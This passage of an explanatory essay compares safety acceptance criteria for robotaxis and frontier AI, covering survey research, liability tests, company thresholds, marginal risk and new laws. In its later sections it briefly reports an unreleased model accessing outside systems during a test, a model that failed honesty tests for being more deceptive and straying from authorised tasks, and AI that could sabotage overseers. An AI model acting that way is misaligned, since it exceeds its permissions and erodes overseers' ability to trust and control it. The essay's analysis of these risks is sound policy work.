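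The law has a similar gap. Before the DMV grants a permit for commercial service, it must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". It can revoke the permit if it later finds such a risk or an imminent hazard. Covington points out that the regulations never define "unreasonable risk". This let the department respond to a problem it might not have thought to put in a rule, but Waymo could not know in advance how many work zones its cars could enter before they lost access to freeways.

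### What would a reasonable driver have done?

Koopman and Widen also propose that after a crash, the manufacturer should be liable for negligence, just as a careless driver would be, if an attentive, sober human driver would have avoided the harm in the same circumstances. The injured person wouldn't have to find the flaw in the software, which would require expensive experts and access to the company's data.

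A crash in Santa Monica shows what such a test would involve. On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off at an elementary school, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and a Waymo hit them. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation, said that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

A computer reacts faster than a person, so it may seem obvious that a human driver would have done worse. But a reasonable driver might have been going more slowly in the first place. Suppose a child appears 10 metres ahead, and any car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A robotaxi that is travelling at 25 miles per hour and reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 12.3 metres to stop:

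11.2 × 0.3 + 11.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 12.3

It would hit the child at roughly 13 miles per hour. A person who had slowed to 15 miles per hour because of the school and took a full second to react would stop in 9.9 metres, just in time. These speeds are invented and don't establish who was at fault in Santa Monica. The example shows that a court would have to consider how a reasonable driver would have approached the school, as well as how quickly that driver would have braked.

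A company with safer robotaxis would pay less under this test because it would have fewer crashes to pay for. If human drivers negligently injured 100 people over some distance, at an average cost of $1 million each, and robotaxis negligently injured 18 over the same distance, the bill would fall from $100 million to $18 million. One objection is that the test is one-sided. If a robotaxi avoided 100 crashes that people would have had but caused one that a person would have avoided, its maker would get no credit for the 100, though human drivers get no such credit either.

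Liability is less drastic than a ban, since the cars can stay on the road while victims receive compensation. But if a repair costs $50 million and a company expects to pay $10 million to the people it injures, the threat of lawsuits may not be enough to make it fix the problem. A regulator with the power to take the cars off the freeway can act before anyone is hurt.

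## Why do people demand more safety from machines than from people?

In surveys, people want self-driving cars to be about four or five times as safe as human drivers, while a positive risk balance requires them to be only slightly safer. Part of this gap comes from mistakes. Most people, for example, overestimate how well they drive. The rest comes from concerns that crash rates don't measure, which regulators have less reason to dismiss.

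### What people do and what they say

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept, a method called revealed preference. He assumed that society has had time to balance the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so their death rates indicate how much risk people will tolerate. Starr suggested that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

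Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results. The voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8 and the involuntary ones a power of about six. The involuntary curve had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, so its position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen thought choice and control affect what people accept, but considered any exact ratio speculative.

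The method would be flawed even with better data, because death rates show which risks people ran, not what they believed about those risks or whether they had an alternative. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus, for example, hasn't shown that they find the death rate on the road acceptable.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues therefore asked people directly, a method called expressed preference. In their 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and thought most of the existing risks were too high. According to Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, this study and a later repetition found that ordinary people would accept the risk from motor vehicles only if it were five to eight times lower. So people wanted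 ordinary cars to be much safer decades before robotaxis were available.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and control

Fischhoff and his colleagues also asked about nine characteristics of each risk, and found that these came down to two dimensions, which later researchers usually call dread and unfamiliarity. People dread risks that seem uncontrollable or could kill many at once, and they are wary of risks that are new or poorly understood. A driverless car is unfamiliar, and its passengers have no control over it.

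Lack of control can't be the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues asked students to imagine a taxi ride, the students were more willing to accept the risks with a human driver than with a computer, although both had the same safety record and the passenger wouldn't control the car in either case.

Unfamiliarity also explains why an accident can have effects out of proportion to its death toll. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 killed nobody outright, but it greatly increased opposition to nuclear power. Slovic argued that people treat such an accident as a signal about how dangerous a technology is. This can be rational. Suppose you are 90% sure that a new robotaxi is ten times safer than human drivers, but think there is a 10% chance that it is twice as dangerous. If it kills someone within its first 10 million miles, you should raise your estimate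 of the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to about 64%, because such an early death is 16 times as likely with a dangerous car. If the first death comes after 300 million miles, that estimate should fall below 1%.

Human driving has a long record, so another death caused by a human driver adds almost nothing to what we know about it. Such a death also reveals the faults of only one driver, while a robotaxi crash can reveal a fault shared by a whole fleet. It therefore makes sense for a robotaxi fleet's first fatal crash to get more attention than an ordinary one, but much less sense to react just as strongly to a crash after the fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

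### Four to five times as safe

The best-known figure for driverless cars comes from Liu, Yang and Xu, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2018). They surveyed 499 people in China, asking one group about a world with human drivers and the other about a world where cars drive themselves. Participants read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" and chose one of four answers, from "never accept" to "fully accept". They then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the death rate that a given share of each group would accept.

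Liu and colleagues then gave a similar questionnaire to 549 people in South Korea. The table compares the yearly risk of death that half of each group would accept with the actual risk on the road at the time.

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from human drivers | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 450,000 |
| Actual risk | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 12,000 |

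In both countries, people accepted between a fifth and a quarter as much risk from self-driving cars as from human drivers. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the ratio of the risk accepted from human drivers to that accepted from self-driving cars was 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. It was lower for injuries, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea, and for crashes that only damaged property, at 3.5 in both countries. The Chinese figures come from the same 499 people as the first survey, so only the Korean figures are new evidence.

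Liu, Yang and Xu treat the four- to fivefold improvement as the point where self-driving cars become tolerable. For the risk to be broadly acceptable, half of the Chinese respondents wanted it about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the road.

These answers are hard to take literally. By the same standard, half of the Koreans would accept human drivers only if the roads were about eight times safer, and half of the Chinese only if they were about 90 times safer. People in both countries still travel by road because they need to get around. Most people also find it hard to judge the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The ratio between the answers for human-driven and self-driving cars is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, since both groups judged the same tiny numbers.

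Liu and colleagues checked the ratio by telling 120 Korean students about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the acceptability of its risks at 4.61, almost the same as the 4.62 that other students had given a human-driven taxi. This suggests that a fivefold improvement is enough, but a smaller one might be too. The researchers did not ask about a taxi that was two or three times as safe, and the gap between the ratings had been only about half a point when the two taxis were equally safe.

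### Trust and the better-than-average driver

To find out why people accept less risk from a computer, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine either a self-driving taxi or a human-driven one with the same safety record. In both countries, students who imagined the self-driving taxi felt more fear and less trust. Lower trust statistically explained part of the difference in how acceptable they found the risk, but fear did not. Both helped explain the difference in their willingness to ride, and fear explained more of it than trust did.

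The students answered all these questions at the same time, so the results don't prove that distrust came first. Someone who finds a risk unacceptable may say afterwards that they don't trust the car. But if trust is the cause, quoting a better crash rate may not help much, since the students trusted the computer less even after being told that the two taxis were equally safe.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans for *How safe is safe enough?*. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Only 11% said they would ride in an automated car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the margin in RAND's most permissive policy. People who thought they were safer drivers also demanded safer cars.

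This demand follows logically from the belief. If you have 66% fewer accidents than the average driver, you are about three times as safe, and a car that is only twice as safe as the average driver would put you at greater risk. But the belief is usually wrong. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, although only half of drivers can be safer than the median.

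In an online experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. These participants then rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but their demands on automated cars hardly changed. A high opinion of one's own driving may therefore not cause high demands on machines, even though the two go together.

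The same experiment suggests that people are demanding of human drivers too. On average, participants wanted a human ride-hailing driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and an automated car to be safer than 79%, so the extra demand on the machine was 11 percentage points. Reluctance to be driven by an average driver therefore explains much of what looks like prejudice against computers.

### Who gets the blame?

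Experiments show that people do not always blame machines more than humans after a crash, so they do not simply hold machines to a higher standard. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described to participants crashes in which a car driven jointly by a human and a computer killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that erred. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale.

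People seem to blame the computer less when they can also blame a human. In one of the experiments, participants gave the car or its maker 76 points of blame when the computer drove alone, but only 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it. Awad and Levine and their colleagues worry that juries could therefore be too lenient towards companies whose cars still need a human driver. Robotaxi companies can't expect the same leniency. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully autonomous vehicles and a lot on manufacturers and the government. They also put more of the blame on the government when the crash was severe, which gives officials another reason to be cautious.

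The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes other research, on partly automated cars, in which people blamed the machine more. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) object in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that the wording of what appears to be the same experiment may have affected the answers, because the computer had a "malfunction" while the human was inattentive.

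Zhang and colleagues showed 206 people in Britain six kinds of traffic incident. Half read that a human was driving and half that a computer was, in otherwise identical events. In five of the six, participants blamed the computer more and trusted it less. In the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the human more. A follow-up experiment suggested they did so because they expected a human to see the danger coming. People apparently blame a driver for failing at things they think that kind of driver does well. If so, the public will be angriest when a robotaxi makes a mistake that seems easy for a computer to avoid, such as failing to brake for something in plain view.

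### Do promises of near-perfection make things worse?

People may blame a company more for its first fatal crash if it has advertised its cars as nearly perfect. Shariff and colleagues argue that they will, citing research on betrayal aversion, people's particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect them. In one experiment, participants awarded higher punitive damages when a smoke alarm started a fire than when a refrigerator did.

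In another experiment, people chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2% chance of not working. The second had only a 1% chance of not working, but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants preferred the first. Among 10,000 people, the first would leave 200 unprotected, while the second would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. If the disease and the harm from the vaccine are equally serious, the second vaccine is better as long as more than one in 100 unprotected people would catch the disease.

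This choice resembles zero-risk bias, the tendency to prefer eliminating a small risk over reducing a bigger one by more. For example, a city might spend its money on a junction where deaths would fall from two a year to zero, rather than one where they would fall from ten to six. The vaccine experiment doesn't show whether zero-risk bias or aversion to betrayal explains the choice, because the risk that people wanted to eliminate was also a betrayal. Nor do the surveys on driverless cars, in which people said how safe a car must be but were not offered such a choice. But both explanations predict that people will resist cars that prevent many ordinary deaths and cause a few new ones.

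There is little direct evidence that promises of safety worsen the reaction to a crash. Shariff and colleagues argue this in their discussion but did not test it. Zhang and colleagues told participants that the computer had an "impeccable safety record", which may be one reason participants blamed it so much, but no group heard the computer described differently. A proper test would describe the same car to one group as nearly perfect and to another as safer than people but certain to crash sometimes, then show both groups the same crash. Without such a test, it is unknown whether candour like that of Waymo's co-chief executive reduces anger after a death, so the main argument for it is that it is honest.

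### Does experience lower the demand?

Polls show that many Americans are wary of driverless cars, but they give less evidence of why opinions change. *3 Questions* (Dizikes, 2017) reports that 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to a 2017 survey by the American Automobile Association. Shariff and colleagues cite later surveys by the same association, in which the figure was 63% in late 2017 and 73% in April 2018. The rise may well be due to a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, but the figure had already fallen 15 points within a year without any comparable event.

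*Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, March 2026) cites an analysis of Pew Research Center data in which about 70% of people were unsure about driverless cars or thought them a bad idea for society. The article doesn't date the survey, so the figure may not reflect opinion in 2026. About 85% also expected job losses, so some of the opposition probably isn't about crashes.

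By the standard in the Asian surveys, Waymo's cars should already be acceptable to many people, at least for injuries. The 82% reduction in injury crashes makes them about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on this measure. But the surveys' main figure is for deaths, and Waymo's record is still too short to prove any reduction in deaths.

People may also become less demanding once they have ridden in a robotaxi. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly relaxed, and sometimes came to trust the car too much. Waymo's paying customers also reveal a preference in Starr's sense, but they chose to get in, so they were probably less worried to begin with. The surveys can't show whether riding changes people's demands, because the researchers asked about imaginary cars when few people had ridden in a real one. National polls probably still include few riders,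 since Burleigh put Waymo's fleet at only around 3,000 cars in at least ten cities.

A better study would question the same residents before and after robotaxis arrive in their city, and compare them with people in a similar city without robotaxis. It should include people who never ride in one, because their experience of the cars is different from a passenger's. Someone who has taken twenty smooth trips has learned that the car usually drives well, whereas a cyclist may have learned mainly that it sometimes blocks the bike lane.

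### Should the criterion follow public opinion?

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some country, and automated cars that could replace them are three times as safe, so they would kill 33. If the government insists on a fivefold improvement because voters want it, 67 more people die every year until the cars meet that standard. The improved cars will then save only 13 more people a year than the earlier ones would have.

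*Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, a law journal article, argues that officials should explain the risks and set the safety criterion themselves rather than follow the public. It reasons that a serious injury is equally bad whatever caused it, so a sensible transport system minimises the total harm from accidents. Shariff and colleagues mostly agree. They want policymakers to resist the public's biases, but to understand them well enough to design policies that people will accept.

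Liu and colleagues give public opinion more weight. They expect public support for self-driving cars to erode if the law allows cars that are only as safe as human drivers, and they fear that the resulting crashes could put people off using them. But they concede that requiring cars to be four to five times as safe could lead to many deaths and keep companies from gaining the experience they need to reach that level. They suggest looking for a middle ground, and say that their model is not meant for immediate use in regulation.

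Part of this dispute disappears once we separate choosing to ride in an autonomous car from allowing it on the road. Most of the experiments asked people to imagine themselves as passengers. Passengers who want a car to be five times as safe can refuse to ride until it is, and the company will lose their fares, but the government doesn't have to ban the car for everyone else. Pedestrians and cyclists can't opt out of sharing the road with it, so their demands should count for more in deciding when to allow it, but we learn much less from these experiments about what they want.

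It also matters whether people would still demand more safety if they were better informed. If someone rejects a car because they wrongly think they are three times as safe as the average driver, a regulator shouldn't write that mistake into law. But a parent who objects to a company testing unfinished software near their children's school may have all the facts right, and more statistics won't answer that objection.

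Experts disagree about what would show that a self-driving car is safe. Between 2019 and 2021, the Driverless Futures? project interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the United States and continental Europe. Some relied mainly on numbers. One AI researcher expected automated cars to become mandatory once they were perhaps ten or a hundred times safer than people. Others, often engineers with experience of safety-critical systems, wanted to know why a car behaves as it does. One of them doubted that anyone could trust a risk figure for a system without understanding its design. Another interviewee thought such details were no use to the public, to whom "you can only really prove safety through experience".

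People seem to judge automated vehicles on more than crash rates. In 2018 and 2019, about 150 people took part in workshops on automated vehicles that the UK Department for Transport commissioned with Sciencewise, a public dialogue programme. They knew that human drivers are dangerous, and many were optimistic about the benefits, especially for disabled people. But they also asked who would be responsible after a crash and who would benefit from the cars. One woman wanted to know how she could be sure she would be safe in a shared driverless car late at night, a risk that crash statistics don't cover.

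When a survey asks only how safe the cars must be, people have to express all these worries as a single number. Some people who ask for a fivefold improvement may really want someone to be accountable, or may not believe the company's figures. This could explain why trust matters so much in the experiments, though nobody has tested whether better oversight would lower the number people ask for.

The workshop participants would support the technology only if it was proven safe and secure. They also wanted clear rules on accountability, new regulatory bodies, and widely available benefits. A government could meet most of these conditions without changing the crash rate it allows.

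## What acceptance criteria do AI developers and lawmakers use now?

Developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, have no equivalent of a crash rate. The main worry is that a model that has answered billions of questions harmlessly will one day help someone build a biological weapon or sabotage the work of the people who oversee it. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a human benchmark. Even so, 12 companies have published rules for handling these dangers since 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Most of these rules concern what a model can do rather than how likely it is to hurt anyone.

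### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is an explicit limit on the probability and size of a harm. In a template from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. To use invented numbers, a company might promise that its model will add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour is also a risk threshold.

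A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical one. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must protect it against theft, and must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

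A capability threshold works like a rule that cars with a top speed above 100 miles per hour need better brakes. Inspectors can check the speed and the brakes, but they can't work out from the rule how many people the cars will kill.

Koessler and her colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A company that sets a risk limit in advance will find it harder to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk remains is acceptable. It can also compare very different dangers and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

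The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues for capability thresholds as a practical compromise in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can rely on accident data and well-understood failures, whereas AI has little history and may fail in unprecedented ways. Capability thresholds are easier to check than risk, and more closely tied to danger than the computing power used in training, which the EU's AI Act uses to pick out models for stricter rules. The Forum concedes that they can miss how people use a model after its release.

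Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose that 200 people with basic training try to make a biological weapon each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2% a year. If a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to that risk, the model may raise each person's chance by at most half, from 1 to 1.5 in 100,000. The company would then set the capability threshold at the point where the model can give that much help.

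A model that made these people five times as likely to succeed would add 0.8 points. If safeguards kept nine in ten of them from getting any help, it would add about 0.08 points, and the company could release it. But if 2,000 people were trying, the same model with the same safeguards would add about 0.8 points, eight times the limit. Nobody knows how many people are trying, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on such a calculation alone.

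The calculation is still useful because a critic can challenge the figure of 200 people more easily than an unexplained threshold. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds instead of waiting for better data. They propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from chemical weapons to economic disruption. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. But the companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, and Koessler and her colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood of harm.

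### Capabilities are hard to measure too

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that automates AI research, a capability that could make every other danger arrive faster. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

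Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the current version of the threshold. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so progress amounts to a factor of 9 a year. Doubling the speed would mean making two years of that progress in one, a factor of 81.

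Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. In July it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. This makes sense if the concern is runaway progress, but a chip shortage could keep a model below the threshold, and the same model would cross it once the shortage ended.

AI progress at five times its 2024 pace, sustained for several months, would cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for the same danger. So would a superhuman AI researcher, whatever the pace. If progress became three times as fast, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed criterion. The companies may accept different amounts of risk, or they may disagree about how dangerous faster progress is. It is hard to tell which without a risk threshold behind each number.

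A safety margin would help with uncertain measurements, as it does for cars. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests with a sixfold margin in the scale of the model. The company dropped this a year later because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has taken a simpler precaution, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. British regulators similarly treat a suspected carcinogen as a real one.

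### How much risk do the companies accept?

Once a model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards are in place, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. The companies use only a few words to describe the level of risk they accept.

| Company and document | Risk it accepts | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | "justified by corresponding benefits" | Weighed against benefits, sometimes relative to other AI systems |
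| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Unspecified, sometimes relative to other AI systems |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | within "acceptable risk levels" | Unspecified |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 announcement | "reduced to manageable levels" | Unspecified |

None of these is an absolute limit. Google DeepMind's phrase comes from *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which describes the safety cases the company reviews before releasing a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels".

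OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company estimates probabilities for several of these risks, but its criterion for accepting them, "sufficiently minimize", sets no maximum probability. The phrase slightly resembles ALARP, but ALARP includes a test for when a company may stop reducing risk. OpenAI leaves that judgement to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders that makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which then decides.

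Anthropic's wording also resembles ALARP in that both involve weighing risk against something else. Under ALARP, a company compares the risk that a precaution would remove with the cost of that precaution, whereas Anthropic compares the whole remaining risk with the model's benefits. Suppose a model is expected to save 10,000 lives a year through medical research and cause 100 deaths a year through misuse, and a cheap filter would prevent half of the misuse. ALARP would require the company to install the filter. If the benefits only have to justify the risks, the model would be acceptable without it.

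Unlike British regulators, Anthropic sets no upper limit on risk, so people who gain nothing from a model could face a high risk because others gain a lot. The company would also judge the benefits of its own product, and when it relies on comparisons with competitors, those benefits include its ability to contribute to safety research.

Anthropic's earlier policy went further than its current one by committing it to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with measures it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers of any AI that could sabotage its overseers make a strong argument that the AI won't do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic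 expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. An honest description of a weak criterion helps regulators see what they would have to add, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

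### Marginal risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both account for the possibility that other companies will release dangerous models. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other models or tools already make possible. If a competitor has released a model that helps novices make biological weapons, a second such model may add very little risk.

This resembles a positive risk balance, since both judge a system against a baseline instead of an absolute limit. But a robotaxi replaces a human driver, so it reduces total harm if it drives more safely. A new AI model usually doesn't replace the old ones, so it can add to the total risk even if it is safer than every competitor.

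The baseline can also move, because each new AI model becomes part of the baseline for the next, whereas human drivers don't become more dangerous when a city approves a robotaxi. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and companies may release any model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. After ten releases the chance could be 2.6%, and after twenty 6.7%, although every release met the criterion. If the companies always compared the total with the original 1%, the second release to raise the risk by the full tenth would fail.

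Fixing the baseline at a particular year would prevent this, and the companies already do so in some of their capability thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. In Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. The companies use these fixed baselines to determine when a model counts as dangerous. They consider marginal risk later, when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs or whether to go ahead with it.

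The defence of using marginal risk as a criterion is that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

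The argument is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's model, a company changes little by withdrawing its own. The argument is weaker for models that might cause a catastrophe on their own. If five companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance per year of causing one, the total chance is about 4.9% per year, and shutting down any one of the models reduces it by almost one percentage point. The reduction would be smaller if that company's customers moved to riskier models, but the company can't assume they would.

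Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. This definition is also circular. If each of three companies treats the risks from the other two as unavoidable, all three can continue, although they could avoid the risk by stopping together.

Both companies have tried to limit the use of this argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit to making it, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but it still lets OpenAI relax them further when the other developer's are weaker.

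Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the company's risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report too. Anthropic also has to disclose when it considers the absolute risk significant. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing AI that can automate AI research, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment sensibly complements the marginal argument, because a company with no close competitor can't justify its own risk by pointing to the risk that others already create. The commitment ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

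### The criteria in use

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. Under its 2025 framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

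On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical. An unreleased model had also accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

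The UK AI Security Institute later tested Astra on its hardest simulated company network, with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the model had broken in on every completed run, and that this supported OpenAI's rating. Outsiders can therefore check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It is much harder for them to check whether the safeguards are good enough, especially when the company is still working out the standard after building the model, a problem that fixing acceptance criteria in advance is supposed to prevent.

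OpenAI's next decision was stricter. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), it had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

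This is good evidence that OpenAI has a release criterion that can stop a product, since cancelling a flagship model a few weeks before launch is expensive. But outsiders can't tell from "the bar" what score the model needed or how far short it fell. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can argue that a model won't cause severe harm by itself because it has "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed on this point, but "sufficiently minimal" could mean one lie in a hundred tests or one in a million.

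OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it may well have fixed the problem. But a company that keeps testing new versions until one passes needs a strict test. If each of five equally deceptive versions has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass. To judge the successor, regulators would need to know how many versions OpenAI tested and whether it changed the tests in between.

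OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, an "aspirational north star". California already requires a safety case from every company that wants to deploy a driverless car.

### What the law requires

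Lawmakers have mostly required AI companies to write down their own criteria and follow them. The main European rules are in the AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a company must set its own criteria for how much "systemic" risk to accept, define tiers of risk based at least partly on capabilities, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead.

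The Code also includes a relative criterion, which lets a company skip some outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) gives such models their own heading in a template for companies that want to follow the Code. The criterion is a reasonable way to avoid repeating tests for minor updates, provided that companies don't compare each model only with the one just before it, which would let small increases in risk accumulate.

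California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from the law's definition of such a catastrophe. The law sets no maximum probability, so a company that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of such an event each year could comply, as could one that accepts 1 in a million.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors can check whether a company kept its promises,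 but they have much less to check if it promised only to keep risk "acceptable".

None of these four sets of rules limits how probable a catastrophe may be, and for now lawmakers have left that decision to the companies. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set such a limit, since the public bears the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and US government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A waiting period is easy to enforce because anyone can count the days, but it makes AI safer only if someone uses the time to find problems and has the authority to act on them.

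A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws.

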